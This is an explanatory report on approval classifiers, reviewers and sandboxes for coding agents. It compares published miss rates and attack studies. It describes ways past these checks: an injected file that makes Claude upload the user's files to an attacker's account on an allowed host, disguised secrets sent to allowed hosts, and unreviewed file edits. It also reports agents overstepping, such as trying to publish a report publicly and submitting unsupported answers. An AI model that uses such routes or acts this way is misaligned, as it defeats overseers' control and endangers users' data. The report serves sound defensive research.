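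The user also has to be able to judge the request. Anthropic argues that most Claude Code users can read shell commands, but many people using Cowork for office work can't. Anthropic recommends an always-on boundary when an exception requires expertise that the user lacks.

A block works the same on the five-hundredth request as on the first, and it works overnight. It also works when the user has been fooled, as in Anthropic's internal phishing exercise, where the person who started the agent might well have approved the upload too. Blocking is therefore better for things that a job rarely needs and whose leak would be hard to repair, such as a folder of login keys. A prompt makes more sense for rare requests whose safety depends on what the user is trying to do.

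Blocking can make legitimate work fail, and the person whose work fails may be able to switch the protection off. In Codex, full access removes the file and network limits along with the approval prompts. The desktop app makes full access slightly harder to turn on by leaving it out of the menu until the user enables it in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. A company can forbid the mode, but its developers will still need some way to do the blocked work. If the company hides the cloud credential file and gives deployment jobs no other way to log in, people will probably run those jobs outside the agent's sandbox.

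## Controlled tests of human and automated approvers

In Anthropic's planted-command study, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's approval classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In other tests, the classifier missed between about 6% and 81% of harmful actions, depending mostly on the kind of action.

### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

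The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| - | - | - | - |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
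| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The published numbers agree with each other, since 143 minus 6 and 937 minus 800 both give 137.

A gap of 800 to 6 is too large to be due to chance. The table also suggests that reviewers like these would add little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

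Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about five in six. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

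The testers risked less than developers working on their own machines. Some may have assumed that the test environment was safe, or that the vendor was paying them to finish the task. Knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer would refuse a command that threatened their own files.

The design may also have favoured the classifier, which compares an action with what the user asked for. The planted text replaced an ordinary request, so it probably had little to do with the tester's task. Harmful actions that grow out of the task are harder to spot. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate problems.

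The study also measured only catches, not false alarms, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published it without the underlying data. Willison accepted that the classifier works better than constant prompts, but he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

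### How the classifier reaches a decision

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. Anthropic's permissions guide and its March 2026 design article together describe this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and block rules, apart from the very broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. It lets read-only actions and edits in the working folder run without review. Changes to protected paths, such as `.git` and shell startup files, are an exception and go to the classifier.
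3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast stage of the classifier. This stage answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
4. If the fast stage objects, a slower stage examines the same material and reasons before it answers. It can clear the action or block it.
5. After a block, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, not a way around the block.

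If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the commands Claude proposes. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because Claude could write a persuasive but wrong justification. It also doesn't receive tool results, because a web page or file might contain an injected instruction. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

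Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether the number Claude uses to cancel a job came from a search of the user's own jobs or was a guess. Claude Code also hides file reads from the classifier, so if Claude reads a key with its file tool and later uploads some text, the classifier has to recognise the secret from the upload command alone. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

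### Its default rules on credentials and outside services

By default, the classifier trusts the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session started, and treats everything else as external. Administrators can add other trusted repositories, storage and domains, but they describe them in ordinary prose that a model interprets, so the results are less predictable than an egress proxy's.

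| Action | Default in auto mode |
| - | - |
| Read the project's `.env` file, or send a credential to the service it belongs to | Allowed |
| Make a read-only web request | Allowed |
| Search credential stores for tokens that work | Blocked |
| Print a live credential into the conversation or a file | Blocked |
| Ask a cloud machine for its own temporary credentials | Blocked |
| Put content from a key or cloud-credential folder into a commit | Blocked unless the user named both the source and the destination |
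| Send secrets or private code to an outside service | Blocked even if the user asks |

The last row covers exfiltration, which Anthropic's configuration guide treats differently from most blocked actions. Most blocks are "soft", so a user can lift one by describing the exact action. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a branch's history, but asking it to force-push that branch does. The built-in rule against exfiltration is "hard", so neither the user's request nor an exception can override it. The rule can therefore block attacks like the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the instruction to upload credentials came from the user, but only if the classifier recognises the upload as exfiltration.

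In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

After repeated blocks, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change how many blocks trigger this. The tester study gives some reason to worry, because testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. But these prompts are rare and follow several refusals, so users may read them more carefully than frequent routine requests.

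### Error rates in March 2026

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocks ordinary work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

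| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
| - | - | - | - |
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes the product usable but increases the number of misses. On real traffic, it cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40, or one in every 250 calls. It also let through roughly 39 theft attempts that the fast stage had correctly flagged, raising the misses from 18 to 57.

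The 17% comes from a small sample. Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, and Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives this 95% interval:

```text
(0.173 + 1.96²/104 ± 1.96 × √(0.173 × 0.827/52 + 1.96²/(4 × 52²))) ÷ (1 + 1.96²/52)
= (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074
= 9.4% to 29.7%
```

The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. The calculation treats the 52 cases as a random sample, but Anthropic collected them from actions that somebody had noticed, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. The 6.6% for the fast stage doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

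In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the branch's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

### Codex's automatic reviewer

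In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a second agent that judges Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include requests to contact a blocked host or edit a file outside the permitted folders. Neither the reviewer nor a user answering prompts normally sees a command that only reads a saved credential.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its own. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. This access helps the reviewer work out what a command would affect, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the tool outputs.

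When the reviewer refuses an action, it returns its reasons. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

Trębacz and colleagues published results for an early version of the reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. If the staff were right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data. With attacks that deleted or altered data included, it refused 90.2% of prompt-injection attacks, though the researchers often agreed with its assessment that the missed cases weren't serious. On a harder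 monitoring test, which counted a run as a success if the reviewer rejected any action in it, it scored 96.1%.

Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Claude Code's classifier missed 17%, but this doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of cases in each test.

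### Attacks from outside testers

Anthropic later commissioned two outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts at data theft, into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

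The 7% is Anthropic's most recent published miss rate for attacks designed to get past the classifier. Anthropic cautions that it isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which uses a classifier. When Claude ran without the classifier, in `bypassPermissions` mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test can't show how much the classifier contributes.

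The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, and 19.03% with full access. This suggests that Auto-review helps, but full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

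### Vague requests and unreviewed file edits

Legitimate requests can also cause problems when they are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine maintenance requests. Each asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects the wording might cover, and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change for each request. For example, a request to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers might match jobs that, according to the key, the agent should leave alone.

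The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in containers with simulated tools, attempted 253 changes. By the answer key, 142 of them went too far.

| Changes attempted | Out of scope | Out of scope but allowed | Authorised | Authorised but blocked |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
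| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

File edits expose a gap in the design, because each simulated environment kept its records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often changed the record directly with its editing tool. The agent used this tool because it was available, not to evade review. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the storage-cleanup tasks.

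As of November 2026, Claude Code still allowed ordinary edits in the working folder without review. Anthropic's reason is that developers can check and undo them with version control. That reasoning suits source code better than files that another system acts on automatically, such as a configuration file that determines which servers run. But the share of edits in the test probably overstates the problem for most teams, because their cluster and storage commands are usually installed and working.

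Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% with no approver. In high-risk environments the classifier caught more out-of-scope actions, but it also blocked 34.8% of authorised ones, compared with 9.2% in low-risk environments.

Ji and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus, to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81% to 79.6%. A more serious limit is that the benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% describe different kinds of work. The benchmark also doesn't test the theft of secrets, where the classifier did much better.

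### What happens when the user states the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84, and the approver in Qwen Code, another coding agent, approved 28 of 35. Each approver judged its own agent's actions, so these rates can't be used to rank the products. The retest counted only actions that reached an approver, so it left out unreviewed file edits.

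Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so a careful person reading the same material wouldn't have known the rule either. One such rule was that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

This is only a partial excuse for the high miss rates. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied strictly, that rule would have blocked the agent's guesses about which files to delete. Instead, the classifier allowed about half of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones, and there was no significant evidence that it could tell the two groups apart.

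When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, all three approvers improved:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

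Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here and 54% in the original run because the classifier's results vary between runs. It approved 13 of the 24 actions in the first round, 10 of the same actions in the second and 16 in the third.

Using a stronger model as the classifier didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to one in 24, but only because the model refused all 197 requests that reached its reasoning stage, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

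Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. In one round with the limits stated, its reviewer gave 76 of the 84 actions a low authorisation rating. It also rated 30 of those 76 as medium risk, but still approved 16 of the 30, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. To fix this, OpenAI would have to change how the reviewer weighs a user's limits against the likely damage, because better information won't help.

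When all three agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence stating the limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A precise request can therefore prevent the problem before any approver is involved. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct, whereas ordinary users will forget some.

### Whether one model should guard another

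Backslash Security, a security vendor, objects more broadly that using auto mode means trusting AI to secure AI. It accepts that the classifier is almost certainly better than the human it replaces, but calls that a low bar. An approver built from a language model can misread a situation much as the agent did, and in Claude Code both are usually Claude models. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in OpenAI's tests sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

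Small miss rates add up when an agent can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be about 20% in three attempts and about 77% in twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block the next. But the number of attempts still matters, because an unattended Claude Code run continues after repeated blocks.

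Anthropic answers that the classifier should be compared with what it replaces, and that it is a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn prompts off or approve them without reading. Anthropic doesn't offer it as a substitute for careful human review or for a sandbox. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, still recommended isolated environments and warned that some risky actions might get through. The sandbox and auto mode can run together.

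That answer is reasonable, but Claude Code's defaults don't follow it. New terminal sessions start with the classifier on and the sandbox off, so unless the user changes these settings, no sandbox limits an action that the classifier wrongly approves. Codex starts with the sandbox on, and OpenAI requires its own staff to keep it on.

Willison describes an attack in which an agent follows a project's setup instructions and runs a helper package before the tests. The package then steals whatever data it can reach. The command looks like ordinary preparation because the harmful code is inside the package. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox that hid the developer's keys and blocked unknown hosts would leave the package far less data to steal and fewer places to send it.

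## Laboratory tests of agents under enforced restrictions

File and network limits also get in the way of legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without enforced limits. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest limits. Three other studies built stricter designs and attacked them with scripts. Most attacks failed, but none of these studies measured how many tasks a real agent completes under its design.

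### The limits in Permission Denied

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four other models in a harness called Terminus-2. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

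The first policy set no limits and gave the agent administrator rights. The second removed only those rights, and the third added limits on all three areas in the table below. Davidovich and colleagues based the limits on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, but they don't claim that the setup complies with it.

| Area | Limit under the strictest policy | What stayed open |
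| - | - | - |
| Network | A proxy allows 205 listed domains and the model provider's address | Code hosts, package registries and rented cloud storage |
| Files | The agent can write only to working folders, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | Reading |
| Privileges | The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't become an administrator | Programs that need no special rights |

The domain list is adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, so it includes sites where strangers can upload files. The official solutions to 36 of the tasks need network access to a total of 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. The researchers left the other 21 off so that the list wouldn't be tailored to the benchmark.

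Before each run, a program checked that every forbidden operation and several workarounds failed, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required check did not pass, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again on a fresh machine.

### The effect on success and cost

Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points under the strictest policy, and costs rose by between 16% and 167%. The agent that lost the least success had the largest increase in cost:

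| Agent | Success without limits | Success under the strictest policy | Change in cost |
| - | - | - | - |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |

Some of this loss was unavoidable. Six tasks require the agent to write to a protected location, and a seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site, which wasn't on the list. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 tasks can be solved within the limits, although they had to write 32 of the solutions themselves.

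On these 82 tasks, average success was 72.5% without limits, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest policy. About three quarters of the drop came with the loss of administrator rights. The network and file limits, together with some further privilege restrictions, lowered success by only another 1.8 points. They might have lowered it more if the researchers had applied them first, because an agent that can't install a package gains little from being able to download it.

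This is encouraging for host rules and limits on writing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding secrets would hinder the agents, because they could still read files everywhere. Codex and Claude Code's sandbox allow much the same read access by default.

Success fell mainly on the 32 tasks whose official solution broke the policy, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50 tasks it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change too small to distinguish from noise. A company could therefore estimate in advance how much a policy would hinder agents by running its existing build and deployment scripts under the new limits. Agents are likely to struggle where those scripts fail.

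### How agents responded to a refusal

Under the strictest policy, the limits blocked 5,800 attempted operations across the 2,051 runs with complete records. About a third of the runs, 675, had at least one. Of the blocked operations, 5,250 were network requests, 392 were attempts to use higher privileges, and 158 were attempts to write to protected files.

Agents that ran into the network limit had an average of 10.5 requests refused. The researchers estimate that 62% of the refused requests went to a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Package installers often retry automatically, so the agents did not necessarily choose to repeat these requests.

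The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, so a company can pay for a long workaround and still get nothing useful.

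In another task, agents needed a statistics package from a blocked site. They tried one source after another until they found the package in an Ubuntu repository that the proxy allowed. This workaround was harmless, but an agent that tried as hard to find a place to upload a file could end up at one of the public sites on the list.

Blocking access can also make results look better than they are. In 13 runs, a task asked agents to count the tokens in a dataset, but the proxy blocked the site that hosts it. The agents still submitted the expected number, possibly from memory, and the benchmark counted the runs as successes.

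The agents knew nothing about the policy in advance and saw only ordinary error messages. An agent that knew the limits might waste less time on blocked routes, but the study didn't test this.

### An isolated cell and a broker

Commey made a much harsher assumption, that an attacker already controls the model, its harness and any code it writes. The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox where it can't directly use the network, access the contents of the project's files or start other programs. It must send a request to a broker outside the cell to do any of these things.

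Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a symbolic link to the project's `.env` file:

1. The broker checks the request's signature and makes sure that nobody has used the same request before.
2. It follows the link, finds `.env`, and notes the number by which the file system identifies that file.
3. The policy requires approval for `.env`, so the broker asks a person. The prompt names `.env`, not `config.txt`.
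4. If the person approves, the agent sends the request again. The broker works out the file afresh, and the approval is valid only if the result is the same. It expires after ten minutes and works only once.
5. The broker opens the file without following any links on the way, and checks the identifying number again before it returns the contents.

The broker keeps a signed log of its decisions and actions. When the agent needs to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox built from the same path rules. That program has no network access and can't start other programs. It also can't request approval, so the sandbox blocks any action that requires approval.

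Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against this design and simpler ones. The "command sandbox" in the table limits file writes and blocks network access for commands, but it doesn't restrict file reads or confine the agent itself.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against a tool allow list | Succeeded against an allow list and command sandbox | Succeeded against the cell and broker | Held for a person's approval by the broker |
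| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Reading or changing protected files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Misusing permitted programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Sending data out or reaching forbidden services | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
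| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The comparison somewhat favors the new design. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests or approvals, which the simpler designs don't have, so those designs were bound to fail against them. The command sandbox also only approximates commercial products. But the difference remains large without those eleven attacks, at 45 successes out of 63 compared with two.

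Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an allowed host. The broker scans outgoing requests for common credential formats, but it can't detect every encoding of a secret. Even a design that identifies files very carefully has the basic weakness of host rules, which don't control what is sent to an allowed host.

Whether a reviewer would reject the 14 attacks held for approval is a bigger uncertainty. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest effect of any single change. The result therefore depends partly on a careful reviewer, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A prompt that names the real file should make the reviewer's job easier, but nobody has tested this with human reviewers.

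The cell and broker also interfered with ordinary work. They completed 43 of 46 test operations, with eight approval prompts, and four of seven longer workflows, while the simpler designs completed all of both. One failed workflow was a build that needed to start another program. Coding agents do this constantly, so the ban on it would be hard to work with.

The slowdown is small by comparison. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, and the programs tested took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the system than without it. At 4 milliseconds each, a thousand small file reads would take about four seconds.

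### Aegis OS and the number of prompts

In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) tried to avoid most approval prompts by giving each agent its own copy of the project. The agent can edit the copy and run commands in a sandbox without asking, but the user must approve changes before the agent moves them into the real project. The user can also grant a lease, which lets later changes through without a prompt for a set time, such as an hour. Changes to files that run automatically, such as build scripts, still need separate approval.

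Zhao applied four approval rules to the logs of 52 real coding sessions, which contained 28,087 tool calls:

| Approval rule | Prompts | Average per session |
| - | - | - |
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 288 |
| Allow edits in the project and a list of simple commands | 8,016 | 154 |
| Use a copy and a sandbox, and ask before changes reach the real project | 1,397 | 27 |
| Aegis OS with leases | 315 | 6 |

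Most of the reduction comes from the copy and the sandbox, which fits Anthropic's experience with its own sandbox. Leases lower the number further, but only because one answer covers several later changes that the user may never look at.

The figures are also estimates, because a script worked out which recorded calls would have triggered a prompt, and agents might have acted differently under the other rules. All the logs came from one organisation. The study doesn't measure whether people review a large set of finished changes better than they review single commands.

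Zhao also ran 80 attacks in eight categories, and none succeeded against Aegis OS on macOS or Linux. Three categories, with ten attacks each, concern credentials and outgoing traffic. For comparison, Zhao built a model of the sandboxes in products like Claude Code and Codex:

| Attacks that succeeded, out of ten | Modelled product sandbox, network on | Modelled product sandbox, network off | Aegis OS |
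| - | - | - | - |
| Reading saved credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sending a token to an unapproved site | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing a token or leaking data through an approved site | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The model is stricter than Claude Code and Codex about secret files, because it hides `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, which both products leave readable by default. It is looser than Claude Code about network access. With the network on, it lets commands reach any host, while Claude Code's sandbox applies an allow list. The comparison shows how much the network setting matters, but it doesn't measure how well either product performs.

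The credential result is stronger on Linux than on a Mac. On Linux, Aegis OS covers the whole home folder with an empty one and reopens only the programming tools that commands need, so it also hides secrets in unexpected places. On a Mac, it blocks a list of known locations. One of the ten attacks tries to read a secret from an arbitrary folder called `custom_vault`, but the published Mac profile blocks that folder by name, so the Mac test doesn't show that Aegis OS would protect a secret in an unlisted folder.

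Starting a sandboxed command took about 6.7 milliseconds on a Mac, and copying a project of 1,000 files took 6.3. A model usually takes at least half a second to respond, so users are unlikely to notice either delay.

### Following a secret from one step to the next

A check that looks at one action at a time can miss a theft made up of harmless-looking steps. One agent might read a secret and save a disguised version in the project's notes, and a second agent might then send those notes to an allowed host. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tries to prevent this by labelling data. Each label records how far the system trusts the data's source and whether the data is sensitive. An agent that reads a file takes on the file's label, and any file it then writes gets that label too.

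The researchers compared three policies on 12 attack sequences and 12 ordinary workflows, each with five steps:

| Policy | Attack sequences stopped | Ordinary workflows completed |
| - | - | - |
| Check each action on its own | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Block most actions after any untrusted or sensitive read | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Track trust and sensitivity separately | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The policy in the second row stopped every attack, but it also stopped an agent that had read a bug report from fixing the bug. A study therefore needs to test ordinary work as well as attacks.

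The perfect score in the last row depends on ordinary workflows that included explicit steps to loosen a label at the right moment, for example after the agent summarises an outside bug report. A real agent would have to take those steps correctly, and a hidden instruction might survive the summary. The system still blocks network access and most shell commands at that point, which limits the damage.

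The same tracking could close the gap that Commey left, because an agent that has read a secret loses network access until the system removes the secret or a person clears the data. But it would also stop the deployment job described earlier, in which a script reads a cloud credential and then contacts the cloud provider. Such jobs need a setup where the agent never reads the credential, as in Airlock and Terok.

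Hegelich and colleagues also tested single actions, using 132 attacks and 120 ordinary calls. Fixed rules blocked 124 of the attacks, including all 22 in the network category and 19 of the 20 in the credential category. The researchers then added five rules to cover the missed attacks, and the system blocked all 132. The first result is the better guide to new attacks, because the second test reused the attacks that the new rules were written to block.

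The system refused none of the 120 ordinary calls. The researchers calculate that the true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, or 15 refusals in a session of 500 calls. A small language model given the same cases blocked every attack but also refused 118 of the ordinary calls. That result is weak evidence about Claude Code's classifier, which wrongly blocked far fewer calls in Anthropic's test. The fixed rules took a median of 0.03 milliseconds per decision, compared with 142 for the small model.

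### How the studies compare

| Study | What it assumes about the agent | Attacks tested | Ordinary work tested |
| - | - | - | - |
| Davidovich and colleagues | It is trying to complete its task | None | 89 tasks with 12 real agents |
| Commey | An attacker controls it completely | 74 scripted attacks | 46 scripted operations and seven workflows |
| Zhao | Its model is untrusted, but its actions go through Aegis OS | 80 scripted attacks | 50 scripted jobs, plus prompt counts from real session logs |
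| Hegelich and colleagues | Outside text may have misled it | 132 single actions and 12 sequences | 120 single calls and 12 workflows |

Scripts are a reasonable way to test a boundary, because a strong boundary should hold whatever the model tries, but they measure usefulness poorly because a real agent changes its plan when something fails. Real agents might complete more work in Commey's cell than the scripts did, by finding permitted alternatives, or they might spend hours on workarounds. Running the 89 tasks inside one of the stricter designs would help show which is more likely.

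The attack counts aren't estimates of risk, either. In all three attack studies, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. Two successes in 74 attacks don't give a real attacker a 3% chance, because the attacker would choose one of the two that work.

### From a test machine to a developer's laptop

These studies show that software can enforce the limits on a particular machine, and they measure the drawbacks of doing so. They can't establish that the limits will hold after a developer has spent a few months changing settings, installing tools and adding exceptions.

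Mistakes were easy to miss even in the laboratory. Commey found eight flaws in the cell and broker while building the attack tests and reviewing the code. Seven were cases of the confusion between names and files that the design was meant to prevent. In Zhao's first Linux tests, two categories of attack failed because a mistake in the sandbox hid the whole workspace, which left the attacks nothing to work with. Zhao corrected the setup and repeated the tests.

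Aegis OS also depends on correct installation. The user has to disable the agent's built-in file and shell tools or redirect them through Aegis OS, and any tool the user misses lets the agent bypass it. Zhao had to relax Ubuntu's default restriction on bubblewrap before the sandbox would run. A developer who doesn't know about that restriction, or isn't allowed to change it, wouldn't get the protection that the tests measured.

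The checks that Davidovich and colleagues ran before each attempt would also be useful to companies that deploy agents. At the start of each session, a company could use each of the agent's tools to try to read a decoy secret and contact a blocked host, and refuse to start the agent if any tool succeeded. It would also need to check that the tools can still read a permitted file and reach a permitted host, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first test.

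## Incidents and disclosed faults

A check like that might have revealed the open internet connection that Claude models used to break into several organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic published that case and most of the others below. Some cases involve a deliberate attack or a fault that an outsider reported. In others, an agent caused the damage while trying to finish its task.

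### Files sent to an approved domain

Claude Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine. The only folders on the computer that this code can access are the one the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Saved passwords stay outside the virtual machine. An egress proxy allows traffic only to listed hosts, including `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API.

Someone outside Anthropic reported a way to get files out despite these protections. According to Anthropic, the attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder, which contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the host, which was on the list of approved hosts.

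Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The allow list controlled which hosts Cowork could contact, but not which account it used there or what it did. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to run the model, but allowing that host also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows every function the host offers.

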